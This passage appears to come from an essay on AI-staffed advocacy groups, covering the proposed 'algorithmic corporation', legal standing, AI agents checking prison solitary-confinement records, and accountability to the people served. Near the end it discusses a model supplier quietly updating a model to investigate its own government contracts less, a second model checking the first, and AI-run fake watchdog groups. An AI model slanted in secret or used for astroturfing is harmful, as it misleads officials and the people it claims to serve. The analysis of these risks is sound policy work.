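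*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a legal form designed for AI, an "algorithmic corporation" that humans own but AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Each of its official acts would carry a secure digital certificate. The owner would first give this certificate to an AI manager, which could then grant limited powers to other AI systems.

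The proposal is meant to hold someone accountable when AI agents cause harm. Courts could trace an act to the corporation's human owners and could also take the corporation's money, which its AI managers would need to pursue their goals. An advocacy group could use the same corporate form to sign contracts and pay for computing without a human approving each step.

An algorithmic corporation would not solve the problem of standing, however. It could sue a supplier that cheated it, but it could not sue over a ban on tenants' marches, because the ban would not injure it. It would also have an owner, whereas a conventional nonprofit has none and a union's members can vote out its leaders.

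### People who cannot organize

The case for AI-staffed groups is strongest for people who could never form an effective membership group. Prisoners can strike only at great risk, and many cannot vote. Children in state care and people with severe dementia cannot run an organization. Chilton and Versteeg find that putting a right in the constitution does little to protect it without organized defenders, and a permanent AI-staffed group that is cheap to run could provide some of that defense.

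Suppose a state holds 50,000 prisoners and limits solitary confinement to 15 days. At one minute per prisoner, a person would need more than 800 hours to check a single day's records. If the state had to release the records, an AI agent could check them all overnight and flag the 40 prisoners whose confinement seemed to exceed the limit. A lawyer could contact them the next morning and sue on behalf of those who agreed.

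An AI-staffed group's persistence would matter as much as its speed. A case about mental health care in California's prisons began in 1990 and was still under court supervision 35 years later. During such a case, volunteers move away and donors lose interest, but an AI agent can check the same records every night for as long as someone pays for the computing. That could make it harder for officials to comply for a year and then quietly stop.

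### Whom the group would answer to

An advocacy group can misjudge what the people it defends want. Suppose the prison service offers to release all 40 prisoners from solitary immediately if they drop the case. An AI-staffed group might want to continue, hoping for a ruling that protects thousands of others, while the prisoners might reasonably prefer to accept the offer. A union's members can replace leaders who ignore them, but these prisoners could only stop being clients, and they might have no other lawyer.

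CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Constitutional Standing of Corporations* argues that judges should ask whether an organization effectively represents the individuals whose rights it wants to litigate, and should look closely when their interests conflict. This would be a sensible test for AI-staffed groups, but it would apply only in court, and much advocacy consists of reports and private meetings with officials.

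A more serious objection is that the AI system's owner could control the group. A donor can influence a group by threatening to stop giving, but a company that supplies the group's AI staff could change how they work without telling anyone. If 300 watchdog groups used the same company's model, a single update that made it slightly less likely to investigate the company's government contracts would affect all of them at once. Human researchers told to look less closely at those contracts could resign or call a reporter. A group could reduce this danger by running an open model on its own computers and having a second model check the first, but whoever controlled those computers would still control the group.

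The same tools would let companies and governments create fake watchdog groups. For the price of one lobbyist, a landlord could run 50 "tenants' associations" that each publish research and answer journalists' questions. Officials would then have to ask who belonged to each association, and a genuine group staffed by AI would have no members to name either.

One remedy is to put the people a group serves in charge of it. In a prisoners' rights group, former prisoners and prisoners' relatives could elect a board with the power to dismiss the director, replace the AI system and approve settlements. The group would then have a small, active membership again. These members might also help if the government froze the group's bank account. The AI agents would stop when the computing bill went unpaid, and somebody would have to notice and object.
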